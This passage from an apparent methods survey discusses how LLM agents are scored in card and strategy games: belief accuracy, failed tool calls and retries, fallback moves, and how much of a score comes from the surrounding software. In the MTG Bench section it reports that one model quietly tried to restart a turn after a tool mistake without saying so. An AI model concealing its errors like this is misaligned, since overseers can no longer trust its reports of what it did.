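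| Same, if all states get equal probability | 0.353 | 0.349 | 0.342 |
| Same, if the belief never changes during a hand | 0.175 | 0.180 | 0.167 |
| Probability on a best response to stated belief | 0.528 | 0.390 | 0.431 |
| Same, for random moves | 0.376 | 0.361 | 0.375 |

The models' stated beliefs were more accurate than equal probabilities but less accurate than keeping the correct starting belief for the whole hand. The overall averages overstate how well the models updated, because many decisions come before the opponent has done anything informative. At later decisions in a hand, the distance rose to between 0.420 and 0.428, about the same as for a belief that never changes.

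The action scores are meaningful only when compared with the random baseline. Kuhn poker offers two moves at each decision, so a random move fits the stated belief half the time. OLMo's score of 0.390 is barely above its random baseline of 0.361.

Some models also ignored their cards. At temperature 0, OLMo always made the same move in Kuhn poker when it had the same seat and options, whatever card it held. A fixed habit like this can match a stated belief by accident, so Kingston and colleagues separately examined the cases where play mostly responded to the state. In those cases, Qwen exceeded the random baseline by 0.19 and Mistral by 0.17, but OLMo fell 0.04 below it.

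### When to withhold a belief score

Kingston and colleagues withhold the belief scores for a combination of model, game and opponent if there are fewer than 30 usable decisions or their program can't match the stated belief to the posterior. They also withhold the scores if the model gave the same action and the same belief across a group of different prompts even though the correct belief changed, or if it never received two different prompts with the same options.

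All the combinations in Kuhn poker, Leduc hold'em and Liar's Dice passed, but 19 of the 24 in Goofspiel and Dark Hex did not. In 12 of these, the game had no chance events and the opponent always played the same way, so the model saw almost the same hand over and over. Two had too few distinct games, and in the last five the model failed to respond to what it saw. Kingston and colleagues publish the withheld figures with the reason beside each. That is better than deleting them, because the last five are evidence about the models that the averages leave out.

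### Why a mismatch is hard to interpret

A model's action may conflict with its stated belief because of differences between the prompts, even if the model didn't ignore that belief. The action prompt in *Instrumenting Failure* doesn't describe the opponent, while the belief prompt specifies one that nobody can exploit. A model might reasonably call because it assumes the opponent bluffs often, then give a low probability of a bluff when the prompt specifies an unexploitable opponent. The belief prompt also sets out the calculation in three steps, so the belief score partly measures how well the model follows instructions.

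Using the same description of the opponent in both prompts would remove one explanation for the mismatch. Asking for the belief and the action in a single answer would link them more closely. But stating a belief might change the model's move, or the model might make up a belief to justify its move.

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict hidden facts about the game from the internal activity of three other open models just before they moved. In four of five tests, the probes were more accurate than the model's own statements. In repeated games with two actions, playing the best response to the probe's prediction would have earned more than the model did in about 95% of games.

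A model that states a poor belief may therefore still have the relevant information, but an accurate probe doesn't prove that the model uses it. When Sobotka and colleagues altered the model's internal activity to represent a different belief, its moves changed only weakly and unreliably. Writing the probe's prediction into the prompt affected the moves more but didn't consistently increase the payoff.

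### More than one right answer

Many games have several equilibria, and a solver finds only one. In Kuhn poker, each player gets one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and may bet one chip. In equilibrium, the first player can bet a jack with any probability α from 0 to 1/3, as long as they bet a king with probability 3α. They never bet a king if α = 0 and always bet it if α = 1/3. These two strategies give the same average result against perfect play, but when the player holds a king, the total variation distance between them is 1, the largest possible.

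The correct belief also changes. If the second player holds a queen and sees a check, the first player has a jack with probability 1/2 in one equilibrium and with certainty in the other. A model that reasoned perfectly from the first equilibrium would therefore give the jack a probability 0.5 below the correct posterior in the second.

Measuring lost value avoids much of this problem in two-player zero-sum games, because every equilibrium strategy is a best response to every other. Kingston and colleagues found that the small models chose a move within 0.01 payoff units of the solver's best at 80% of decisions in Kuhn poker and 87% in Leduc hold'em, but only 51% in Goofspiel. With three or more players, different equilibria can give a player different results, so even lost value depends on which equilibrium the evaluator chooses.

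### From small games to large ones

Kuhn poker has 12 information sets, Leduc hold'em 936 and one-die Liar's Dice 24,576, while no-limit hold'em has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) uses simple games without hidden information partly because the best moves can be computed exactly when a game is small enough. This is a good reason to choose a game for testing, but a game chosen this way isn't necessarily representative.

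Results vary widely even among small games. Compared with random moves, Qwen's moves matched its stated beliefs 30 percentage points more often in Liar's Dice, 13 points more often in Kuhn poker, and 7 points less often in Dark Hex. A model might do better in hold'em than in an obscure small game because so much has been written about hold'em strategy, or worse because a longer game gives errors more time to build up. Sobotka and colleagues compared changes in the models' internal beliefs with the changes Bayes' rule requires. The correlation fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the repeated games and by turn 3 of an enlarged version of Kuhn poker.

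Kingston and colleagues' findings also depend on the settings. When they raised the temperature from 0 to 0.2, the number of combinations in which a model's action never changed with the state fell from 16 to 5, but the belief results hardly changed. Their models were small and not trained for extended reasoning, so the scores are a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026.

Small games are more useful for checking the scoring methods. Before using play-outs or a judge in hold'em, an evaluator can try them in Leduc hold'em, where a solver can compute the true regret. Evaluators can also test a method on programs whose behaviour is known. Kingston and colleagues tested their adaptivity measure with a program that learns from its opponent's actions. Against the opponent that always bets in Kuhn poker, the program's winnings rose from 0.14 chips a hand in the first 100 hands to 0.34 afterwards.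 But the measure compares the first thousand hands with the second thousand, and the program had finished learning by then, so the measured change was only 0.04, within the range found for the language models.

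## What should happen when a tool call fails?

Luck corrections and decision scores need a move, but sometimes the agent instead sends an invalid call, one the game program can't carry out because it is malformed, illegal or late. The evaluator needs a rule for handling these calls, and in a match with hundreds of calls, that rule can affect the result more than the cards do.

Failure rates vary widely between models. *Alpha-Kitten* recorded 21 illegal moves by Gemma-4-31B in 135,319 decisions (0.016%). In *LUDOBENCH* (2026), which uses positions from the dice game Ludo, DeepSeek-Chat and Claude 3.5 Haiku chose illegal moves less than 1% of the time, while Qwen-2.5-7B did so about 40% of the time. Qwen made no illegal moves after rolling a six, when it only had to choose between bringing out a new piece and moving an existing one.

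### Agent errors and test errors

| Failure | Example | Usual source |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed arguments | A discard call that names no card | Agent |
| Nonexistent tool | A call to "peek" in a game that has no such tool | Agent |
| Illegal move | Discarding a card just taken from the discard pile | Agent |
| Legal move based on a misread state | Calling a bet because two cards of different suits look like the same suit | Agent |
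| Timeout | No answer within 120 seconds | Either |
| Provider outage | The model company's server returns an error | Test |

An evaluator can decide whether to count a failed tool call against the agent by asking whether the failure would be just as likely if they sent the same prompt again on a healthy server. If so, the failure is part of how the agent plays and belongs in its score. By this standard, an outage never counts against the agent, although a company that wants to use the model may care about outages for other reasons.

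Some failures that look like the agent's fault are caused by the test's settings. GameLab's sample configuration allows Claude Opus 4.6 up to 16,384 tokens (word fragments) per answer and Grok 4.1 only 8,192. If an answer reaches the limit before the tool call is complete, the call is malformed, and a higher limit would have prevented the error. Such errors are probably rare for that version of Grok, which doesn't reason at length before answering.

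A timeout can mean that the model thought for too long or that the connection was slow. *Cards Against Contamination* (Alrashed, Wang and Orabona, 2026) presents TCG-Bench, a test based on a new trading card game. TCG-Bench times each move from sending the prompt to receiving the full answer, so network delays count against the model. Fewer than 0.3% of moves reached the 60-second limit, which makes the distinction unimportant here.

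Illegal moves are usually easier to attribute to the model. All five models in GameLab's gin rummy tests tried at least once to discard the card they had just taken from the discard pile, even though the prompt prohibited it. But an evaluator shouldn't count every rejected move as an error. In Dark Hex, trying an occupied cell is a normal way to locate an opponent's stone.

The information the harness supplies also affects the error rate. In *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026), 12 models played winning endgames in Chinese chess against a strong program. When the harness showed the board and the legal moves after every turn, the models lost 2.7% of games because of invalid or missing commands. When they saw the board only once and had to follow the game from the list of moves, they lost 27.6% of games for that reason. The prompts also differed in other ways,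 so the missing board may not explain the whole increase.

Evaluators should count each type of failure separately because the remedies differ. *LLM CHESS* (2025) found that 62.1% of errors were responses that the program couldn't interpret and 37.9% were illegal moves. Clearer format instructions might fix many of the uninterpretable responses, but they won't help a model that has lost track of the position. Cipolina-Kun and colleagues combine illegal and suboptimal moves in a single error rate, so a high rate could mean either poor rule-following or poor tactics.

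### One error in a long match

Under the simplest rule, an agent forfeits the match when it sends an invalid call. The sample agents from ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of interactive games, work much like this. If the model adds a comment to the name of its action, the program raises an error and the game ends.

A low error rate can still ruin most matches under this rule. Suppose an agent makes an error in 0.5% of its calls, independently each time. In a Game Arena poker match, with about 258 calls per side, the probability of at least one error is

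1 − (1 − 0.005)²⁵⁸ ≈ 0.73.

If both agents have this error rate, only about one match in 13 gets to the end without a forfeit.

The rule can also reverse a ranking. Say agent A would beat agent B in 60% of matches played to the end, but A makes errors in 0.5% of its calls and B in 0.1%. About 79% of matches now end in a forfeit, and A is responsible for five out of six of them. A wins

- 13% of all matches because B makes the first error;
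- 13% by playing better poker in the 21% of matches without an error.

A's win rate is therefore 26%, which makes it look far worse even though it is the better poker player. To forfeit fewer than 1% of matches, an agent could make no more than one error in about 26,000 calls. Even Gemma's seemingly negligible error rate in *Alpha-Kitten* would make it forfeit about 4% of matches of this length.

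*MINDGAMES* analyses a 2025 competition that had a similar problem. In Secret Mafia, a six-player game similar to Werewolf, an agent had one retry after an error and forfeited the game if it made a second consecutive error. The top agent in the division for small models made errors in 4 of its 130 games and forfeited all four. Another 61 ended because another player forfeited, so half of its games ended by forfeit. Games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with the usual 8 to 12.

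*MINDGAMES* calls this an "error-survival confound", because an agent can climb the ranking by outlasting players that fail. It suggests reading a ranking as a measure of robustness to opponents' errors when more than about 30% of games contain an error and the typical failed game ends before half its expected length. Those thresholds are rules of thumb, but Secret Mafia is well past both.

An immediate forfeit makes sense if errors would be just as serious wherever the agent will be used. It is a poor rule for comparing skill at cards, at least until error rates are far below 0.5%.

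### Retries are not independent

A single retry seems to solve the problem. If the retry also fails 0.5% of the time, independently of the first attempt, both attempts would fail on only 0.0025% of decisions, and about 0.6% of matches would contain an unrecovered error.

In practice, a model that has misunderstood a rule will often misunderstand it again. Let *e* be the error rate and *q* the chance that the retry fails after a first failure. The formula becomes 1 − (1 − *eq*)²⁵⁸, which for an error rate of 0.5% gives:

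| Chance that the retry also fails | Matches with an unrecovered error |
|---|---|
| 0.5% (independent) | 0.6% |
| 12% | 14% |
| 50% | 48% |
| 95% | 71% |

In Chai and colleagues' results, four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, recovered from at least 88% of their rejected actions. Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M2.5 recovered from under 5% when they couldn't see the current board. Allowing a retry therefore helps some agents far more than others, even if they make the same number of first errors.

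The evaluator must also decide what the model sees before it tries again. Without an error message, the retry repeats the original prompt, and a model at temperature 0 will usually give the same answer. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, found that an error message can hinder rather than help very small models. Gumaan tested eight models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters on Sokoban, Connect Four and Othello, and compared the probability of a failed move before and after the harness added that move and an error message to the conversation.

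On average, the record of the failure made the failed move about four times as likely per token. Almost all of the increase came from the text of the move in the conversation, and the error message made little difference. The effect was clear in four of the eight models, while Llama-3.2-1B became less likely to repeat the move. The record raised the probability of moves that the model would not otherwise have chosen and lowered the probability of moves it already favoured, though the model still repeated 38% of the favoured moves when it always picked the most likely token.

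Telling the models not to repeat a failed move had no effect, and retrying from a clean prompt led to the most repetition. Describing the error without naming the move prevented most of the repetition on average. The leading models are much larger and, judging by Chai and colleagues' recovery rates, respond much better to feedback. But an evaluator who includes small models should check whether the retry prompt is causing some of those models' failures.

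GameLab gives each model up to three tries per turn. Its retry prompt contains the error message, the model's full failed response and the available actions. Gumaan's results suggest leaving out the failed response for small models, though listing the available actions may offset the harm of including it.

GameLab's time limits also make retries less useful to slow models. Each try can take up to 120 seconds, but the whole turn can take only 200. A model that spends 110 seconds on its first try has 90 seconds left for the rest of the turn, while one that answers in 10 seconds can easily use all three tries.

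In games with hidden cards, an error message must not reveal anything that the player couldn't otherwise know. If a gin rummy agent tries to discard a card it doesn't have, the program can reply that the card isn't in its hand. If the program replied that the opponent has the card, the agent would gain an advantage from its error.

### Moves made by the harness

If the retries fail too, the harness can continue the match with a fallback action, such as folding in poker or choosing a legal move at random. The agent then forfeits one decision instead of the whole match, but the result partly reflects the harness's choice as well as the agent's play.

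Even a cautious fallback can hurt an agent's results. At an error rate of 0.5%, an agent makes about 1.3 errors per 100 hands of poker. If the harness folds each time and gives up an average of 4 big blinds (a made-up figure), the agent loses about 5 big blinds per 100 hands, as much as a strong professional usually wins. A random fallback could be worse, because in no-limit poker it might bet all the agent's chips.

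TCG-Bench shows how much can depend on the way the harness extracts a move from the model's answer, before any fallback applies. Alrashed and colleagues use two methods, both of which fall back on a random legal move if they find nothing. Strict parsing accepts only a move placed between two prescribed markers. Soft parsing searches the whole answer for the last legal move mentioned and tolerates small differences in wording.

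Qwen3-235B won about 20% of games with strict parsing and 33% with soft parsing against an opponent that tries two random play-outs per move. (The full results give 15.4% for strict parsing, which would make the gain larger.) Against an opponent with ten play-outs, Qwen3-30B's win rate rose from about 5% with strict parsing to 15% with soft parsing. The losses under strict parsing came partly from missing markers, so the strict scores alone would make the models' strategy look worse than it was.

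Soft parsing replaces some random moves with the models' own, so these gains also suggest that the models' choices were better than random. The strict format may be part of why Alrashed and colleagues describe current models as worse than a random player.

Soft parsing can also make errors. If a model writes that it will attack instead of casting Fireball, a parser that takes the last legal move in the answer will choose Fireball. Alrashed and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of matching rules can change scores, and they publish results for both methods.

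Alrashed and colleagues also compare English and Arabic versions of the game. Qwen3-32B followed the format in 89.2% of English answers and 76.8% of Arabic ones, so the harness chose a random move more than twice as often in Arabic. The model's win rate was 47.4% lower in Arabic, but the gap narrowed to 31.7% when they counted only correctly formatted answers. Formatting errors may therefore account for about a third of the apparent difference in strategy. The size of the gap is uncertain because a chart shows win rates of 21.5% in English and 11.2% in Arabic for this model at the middle difficulty, while the full results list 17.5% for both.

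A default move can hide errors completely. *MINDGAMES* includes a three-player version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player chooses whether to cooperate with the others or betray them. When an agent's choice is invalid, the program enters "cooperate", and the logs for this game contain no errors. An agent that can't produce a valid choice would look like a trusting player, and opponents who betray it would get the highest payoff.

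### Server load in the Werewolf audit

The same fallback rule can hurt one role more than another. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines this in 1,080 games of nine-player Werewolf. Three werewolves choose a victim each night, and a witch on the opposing side can save the victim or poison someone. The harness extracts an action from the model's answer, removes text that shouldn't enter the game, checks the action against the rules and substitutes a safe legal action if the action breaks them.

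If the witch's call fails, the safe action may be to do nothing, which wastes her turn. If one werewolf's call fails, the others can still choose a victim. Suppose a busy server makes 20% of calls fail independently, and one valid choice is enough for the werewolves. The witch then loses 20% of her actions, while three werewolves lose only 0.2³ = 0.8% of their shared kills. The werewolves would win more often, and an evaluator who didn't record the failures could conclude that the model is better at deception than at deduction.

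Gao and colleagues looked for this problem but didn't find it. They ran one set of games at a concurrency setting of 4 and another at 32, and no model calls failed in either set. The werewolves' opponents won 39% of 200 games at the lower setting and 30% of 100 games at the higher one. The 95% interval for the difference is about −2 to 20 percentage points, so the difference may be due to chance, but the test is too small to rule out an effect of load on results.

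The audit mainly compared agents with and without a running estimate of who the werewolves were. Over the same seeds, the werewolves' opponents won 78 of 200 games with the estimates and 41 of 200 without them. In the games with estimates, the harness used a fallback for 28 of 11,724 decisions, or 0.24%. Those fallbacks affected at most 28 games, so they can't explain all 37 extra wins. Ruling out fallbacks entirely as an explanation would also require the count for the games without estimates.

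### Excluding failed games

Another option is to drop any game in which a tool call fails. If calls fail more often in difficult games, the remaining games will be easier on average, even though dropping a game gives neither side a win or a loss.

Suppose half of all deals are easy for an agent, which wins 70% of them, and half are hard, with a win rate of 30%. Its overall win rate is 50%. It thinks longer about hard deals, however, and times out in 30% of those games but only 2% of the easy ones. Out of every 100 games, 49 easy and 35 hard ones remain, and the win rate among them is

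(49 × 0.7 + 35 × 0.3)/84 = 53%.

Excluding timeouts would rank the unreliable agent above an equally good agent that always answers in time and scores 50%. If timeouts count as losses, the unreliable agent scores 45%. Exclusion also gives an agent that is losing an incentive to stop responding.

Incomplete records can have a similar effect. The *MINDGAMES* dataset has no record for a player who never acted, such as a villager the mafia eliminated on the first night. Anyone who uses these records to study how villagers play will therefore miss some of the villagers who did worst.

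Excluding games is most defensible when the provider has an outage. *LLM CHESS* deletes the logs of games with connection failures and plays the games again. Keeping the logs would be better, because long answers may be more likely to hit a connection failure, and the deleted games would then differ from the rest. Most card games don't need to be restarted, because the game program can wait until the server recovers and the harness can then send the same prompt again.

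### Valid calls, wrong cards

A validity check can't catch a legal move that the agent chose because it misread its hand. Provost and colleagues found, for example, that GPT-5.3 mixed up suits in about 2% of its poker hands. The mix-ups usually began with the first decision and persisted through the hand. At that rate, 87% of 100-hand matches would contain at least one misread hand, even if the agent never sent an invalid call.

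Provost and colleagues saw such errors in every language model they tested, and treat them as a weakness of the models. Their examples suggest that the test's card notation may also be a cause. In all five published cases of confused suits, from GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.5, the second card is a spade. In the examples, "Qd9s" means a queen of diamonds and a nine of spades, but in poker shorthand "Q9s" means a queen and a nine of the same suit. The models may be confusing the "s" for spades with the "s" for suited. An evaluator could test this by writing out the suits in words.

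An evaluator can detect that a model has misread its hand only if the model states which cards it has. The evaluator could automate the check by requiring the model to list its cards in every call and having the program compare the list with the real hand. This requirement might also make misreadings less frequent, so it should apply to every agent in the comparison.

MTG Auto Deck's *MTG Bench* (2026) makes handling the cards part of the test. The model plays the trading card game Magic: The Gathering without a program that enforces the rules. It has tools for simple operations on its deck, such as drawing a card, returning one to the bottom and shuffling. It must combine these to carry out more complicated effects, and keep track of everything else itself. GPT-5.5 then judges whether each turn was legal and scores it.

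A tool call can succeed and still break the rules of the game. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 returned a card to the deck by mistake and then reported it. Claude Fable 5 made a mistake with a tool and tried to restart the turn without saying so, which the judge caught afterwards. An unreported restart could matter a great deal in a game with hidden cards, because the model may already have seen cards it wouldn't otherwise know.

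At the medium reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 scored 95.4, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 39.8. These scores depend heavily on carrying out turns correctly, so a low score doesn't show that a model would choose bad moves if a program handled the cards. GPT-5.5 also judged its own turns. MTG Auto Deck reports that models were much better at checking a turn than at playing one legally. This supports using a model as judge but doesn't rule out bias in its own favour.

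### What to log and report

For every call, the log should contain the raw response, the action the harness extracted, the type of any error, the number of tries, any fallback action and the response time. GameLab records most of this, along with how each hand ended. Gao and colleagues also record the server load for each set of games, which lets them compare failures at different loads.

A published comparison should then give, for each agent:

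- the number of calls and the error rate for each type of failure;
- the share of errors that a retry fixed;
- the share of decisions that the harness made by fallback, separately for each role if roles differ;
- the number of matches that ended because of the agent's own errors and because of an opponent's;
- the number of matches that the evaluator excluded or replayed, with reasons.

*MINDGAMES* reports forfeits by the agent and by its opponents separately, which revealed the problem in Secret Mafia. Its figures also show why "error" needs a careful definition. It reports that 50.3% of all Secret Mafia games in the final stage contained an error, yet each of the top three small-model agents had only one error-free game out of more than 100. The two counts apparently treat silently corrected actions differently.

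Evaluators should also report the results under two failure rules, one that allows retries and fallbacks and one that forfeits the match at the first error. They can get both from one set of matches if the harness uses retries and fallbacks and logs every error. To calculate the forfeit results, they award each match with an error to the opponent of whoever made the first one. Matches played under the forfeit rule can't provide both results, because they stop at the first error and don't show who would have won.

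In the earlier example, agent A would win about 60% of matches with one independent retry and 26% under immediate forfeit. Publishing both numbers would show that A plays better poker but B makes valid calls more reliably. If two agents finish in the same order under both rules, invalid calls are unlikely to explain the ranking.

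## How much of the score is due to the software around the model?

Even if an agent never sends an invalid call, its score can depend heavily on its harness, which controls what the model sees before each move and which moves it can choose. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects examples from coding tests, where the effect can be larger than the gap between models. On one set of programming problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% with a harness built for coding and 34% with a general-purpose one, while GPT-5 solved 46% and 12%. Both lost 34 points, so Claude's lead stayed at 22 points. But o4-mini lost nearly 48 points, so it looked weaker relative to both models with the general-purpose harness.

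### What the harness controls

| Choice | What it does in a long game |
|---|---|
| Past turns | A full transcript keeps every clue but grows with each move. A summary stays short but may leave out something that matters later. |
| Legal moves | A list prevents most illegal moves and reminds the model of options it might have missed. |
| Strategy advice | Written guidance supplies knowledge that the model lacks or fails to apply. |
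| Calculators and solvers | A tool can work out odds or even recommend the move. |
| Reasoning limit | A higher limit lets the model compare more options, at a higher cost per move. |

More reasoning doesn't always help. Alrashed and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without its thinking mode, in which the model reasons before it answers, on their trading card game. Thinking raised the win rate from 46.0% to 52.4% against the weakest opponent, which tries one random play-out per move, but lowered it from 17.2% to 11.0% against an opponent that tries five. Each figure comes from about 600 games, and both differences exceed two standard errors. Alrashed and colleagues suggest that a skilled opponent can exploit the thinking mode's strategies more easily, but they didn't test this explanation.

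Plomecka and colleagues report direct matches between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in nine Game Arena games, with the average number of reasoning tokens each model used per turn. The model that used more tokens won the series in seven games and tied in one. The exception was chess, where the two used nearly the same amount and Claude Opus 5 lost all eight games. The models set these amounts themselves, so the pattern doesn't prove that the extra reasoning caused the wins. Still, capping reasoning at a low level might well change which model wins.

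### Comparing models or complete agents

If two models receive the same prompts, memory and tools, a reliable difference between their results must come from the models. This is the argument for using the same harness when comparing models, as *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* recommends. A shared harness also makes a result easier for others to reproduce, provided the evaluator publishes the harness.

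A common harness can still favor one model. Its developers usually tested it with a particular model and adjusted the prompts until that model played well. Another model may have learned to use different tools in training, or may need the rules in a different order.

The reason to compare complete agents, each with the harness its developer prefers, is that people use complete agents. A company choosing one wants to know how well it works as delivered, and may not care how much of its performance comes from the model or the memory. The comparison is fair as long as all agents have the same limits on time and spending and the evaluator attributes the result to the whole agent. It can't show which model would play better if the harnesses were swapped.

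### Memory in Slay the Spire 2

Cheng and colleagues built AgenticSTS to test what different kinds of memory contribute to a long game. A run of Slay the Spire 2 takes a median of about 80 minutes and 67 strategic model calls. Many agents add each observation and answer to one growing conversation. AgenticSTS instead writes a new prompt for each strategic decision, using up to five parts:

- fixed instructions;
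- the current state, with the legal actions and the answer format;
- rules for the relevant cards, enemies and events;
- summaries of earlier runs, which Cheng and colleagues call episodic memory;
- strategy guides, or "skills", each of which the harness adds only when its trigger fits the situation.

A short note on the current strategy can also carry over from one decision to the next. Experimenters benefit because they can switch off each part separately.

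In the main experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro played at the lowest difficulty under five conditions. A smaller model or simple rules handled the minor decisions, so even here the score belongs to more than one model. Cheng and colleagues froze the memory during the test, because otherwise later runs would have benefited from earlier ones. They counted the first ten completed runs in each condition:

| Condition | Wins | 95% interval for the win rate | Average score |
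|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 3 of 10 | 11–60% | 70.4 |
| Full prompt | 4 of 10 | 17–69% | 69.6 |
| Full prompt and human-written skills | 6 of 10 | 31–83% | 85.5 |
| Full prompt and skills filled in from templates | 6 of 10 | 31–83% | 83.3 |
| Full prompt, human-written skills and summaries of earlier runs | 6 of 10 | 31–83% | 82.1 |

The strategy guides made the largest visible difference, but the difference could easily be luck. For 3 wins against 6, the *p*-value is about 0.37, so equally good agents would differ at least this much in more than a third of such experiments. Pooling the three conditions with skills (18 wins in 30) and the two without (7 in 20) still gives a *p*-value of about 0.15. If the true win rates were 30% and 60%, an evaluator would need about 40 runs per condition, each condition taking some 53 hours of play, for an 80% chance of a significant result.

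The effect of the summaries of earlier runs is even less clear. Adding them changed the average score by −3.4 points, with a 95% interval from −21.7 to +14.9, so they could have been quite harmful or quite useful.

Cheng and colleagues then gave the same frozen skills and summaries, which came from Gemini's runs, to two other models:

| Model | Runs per condition | Score with bare prompt | Score with skills and summaries |
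|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 70.4 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 41.3 | 33.8 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5 | 14.6 | 26.9 |

Qwen gained about as many points as Gemini, while DeepSeek lost 7.5. The order of the models didn't change, but DeepSeek's lead over Qwen shrank from 26.7 points to 6.9. With five runs in each cell, these differences are very uncertain, but they show why an evaluator should check whether advice learned from one model's games suits the others.

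Cheng and colleagues also compared complete agents by running two public ones, STS2MCP and CharTyr, with Gemini 3.1 Pro and their original harnesses. Both agents keep the whole game in a growing conversation. Each lost all five of its runs, with STS2MCP reaching floor 17.6 on average and CharTyr reaching floor 5.6. One STS2MCP run eventually sent about 500,000 tokens per call, whereas the part of AgenticSTS's prompt that changes between decisions had a median of about 5,000 tokens.

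The gap is too large to be luck alone, since even AgenticSTS with the bare prompt won three games and averaged 70.4 points. But it doesn't show that long transcripts hurt play, because CharTyr also sent many invalid actions, and the agents differed in their reasoning settings, the exact version of the game and how many moves one call could cover. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and leave for later work the controlled test of using a growing transcript inside their own harness.

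### Written advice in poker

*PokerSkill* tests a harness that does much more of the analysis. Before each decision, a program classifies the shared cards, the strength of the agent's hand and the betting so far. It then selects advice for that situation from a library written by experienced players. The library covers about 60 betting sequences and 23 classes of hand.

The program also limits what the model can do. Each class of hand has one budget for betting and another for calling, and large bets use up more of the budget. With a pair made with the highest shared card, for instance, the model can usually bet in two rounds and call in all three. Once a budget runs out, the program removes the corresponding actions from the list the model chooses from.

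These are the luck-corrected results against GTO Wizard's program, in bb/100:

| Model | Plain prompt | With advice and filtered actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 ± 2.5 | −5.7 ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 ± 2.8 | −8.7 ± 6.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 4.4 | −8.0 ± 2.9 |
| No language model | – | −13.2 ± 1.9 |

If the margins are standard errors, as labeled in the caption, the improvements for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are statistically significant (*z* is about 2.3 for each). The improvement for Claude Opus 4.7 is similar in size, but its guided score is too uncertain for the improvement to be significant.

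The last row comes from a program with no model, which uses the same library and always takes the first action on the filtered list. It did as well as GPT-5.5 with a plain prompt. The harness therefore contains a good deal of poker skill, and a guided agent's score partly measures how well the people who built it play poker. Guided GPT-5.5 lost 7.5 bb/100 less than the program (*z* = 2.6), so the model clearly added something. For the two Claude models, the gain over the program could be luck.

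Taking the first action on the list is also a weak control, because the harness doesn't rank the actions. A program that picked at random, or followed a slightly better rule, might lose less, and then less of the score could be attributed to the language model.

The design also can't show which part of the harness helped. Models with plain prompts sometimes misread their cards. The harness labels the type of hand, and correct labels alone might account for much of the improvement. An experimenter could test this by running one version with only the labels, one with labels and advice, and one with labels, advice and the filtered list.

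The gap between the best and worst of the three models shrank from 7.2 to 3.0 bb/100 with the guidance. The uncertainty is large, but we should expect some narrowing whenever a harness removes most of the bad moves. Such a harness can produce a strong agent and still be a poor way to compare models.

### When a solver supplies the move

A solver can take over even more of the decision. Lin, Dai and colleagues, in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to call a tool that returns a solver's recommended action, together with figures such as the hand's winning chances. They compared this agent, ToolPoker, with the original model and with a version trained on expert-style explanations and a solver's ratings of its moves, but without access to the tool during play. The table gives average winnings in chips per 100 games against four programs:

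| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Leduc hold'em | Limit hold'em |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −73.0 | −121.6 |
| Trained, without a solver during play | −40.5 | −77.6 |
| Trained to call a solver | +6.8 | +45.0 |

The agent with the solver did better than the other trained version against all four opponents in both games, so luck is an unlikely explanation, even though each match had only 100 games.

However, these results are weak evidence about the model's own judgment. Training rewarded the model for choosing the same action as the solver, so an agent that always called the solver and copied its answer would have done very well. The trained model lost only 3 chips to CFR+, the solver-based opponent in Leduc hold'em, as we would expect if it copied the solver almost perfectly. Lin and colleagues attribute the small remaining losses to occasional errors in calling the tool.

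The training and the tool also changed together. Testing the original model with the tool, and the ToolPoker model with the tool switched off, would help separate their effects. Testing the solver alone against the same opponents would show how much the language model raises or lowers the score.

The model can still matter when a solver computes the strategy. In *Abstraction Agent*, Li and Huang (2026) use a language model to prepare a poker problem for a solver. The model reads a description of the game and proposes features of a hand, such as how easily later cards could beat it. It scores every possible hand on those features, and an ordinary program sorts similar hands into groups. The solver finds one strategy for each group, so a poor grouping leads to a strategy that an opponent can exploit.

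Li and Huang tested this on two poker positions, using exploitability (how much a strategy loses to the opponent best adapted to beat it). The model supplied features for grouping hands but never chose a move. The baseline grouped hands by their average chance of winning. With 100 groups, exploitability in the two positions was 0.36 and 0.40 times the baseline using GPT-5.5's features, 1.07 and 1.36 times using Llama-3.3-70B's in the same harness, and 1.96 and 3.70 times using Qwen-2.5-32B's. Changing the model therefore had a large effect on exploitability.

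However, with the harness set to only 20 groups, GPT-5.5's strategies were about 30% *more* exploitable than the baseline. An evaluator who tested only that setting would have concluded that the model's features didn't help.

### A changed harness is a new competitor

A rating summarises results as if one player of fixed strength had produced them. If an agent wins 40 of 100 matches, and then wins 60 of the next 100 after its developer improves its memory, the combined win rate of 50% describes neither version.

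When a model's harness changes, Plomecka and colleagues enter the model as a new submission. In September 2026, they moved eight of Game Arena's models to an updated common harness and played 34,725 new episodes with them, nearly a quarter of the episodes used for the current ratings. They excluded the earlier versions' results from those ratings.

All eight models gained between 20.6 and 101.3 Elo points. An advantage of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of games. Over the same period, the ratings of the 15 models whose submissions hadn't changed moved by between −27.0 and +19.2 points. Those shifts came from new opponents and additional games, so they show roughly how much a rating can move without a new harness. The eight models gained about 66 points on average, well beyond that range. This average is not an exact measure of the harness effect, because the pool also grew from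 23 to 39 models.

The update also changed the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 81 points behind Claude Sonnet 5, which kept its old submission, to 13 points ahead. Only 2 of the 105 pairs among the 15 unchanged models switched places between the two leaderboards, compared with 34 of the 253 pairs among all 23 original models. Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, was 0.96 for the unchanged models and 0.73 for all 23.

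### Games the model already knows

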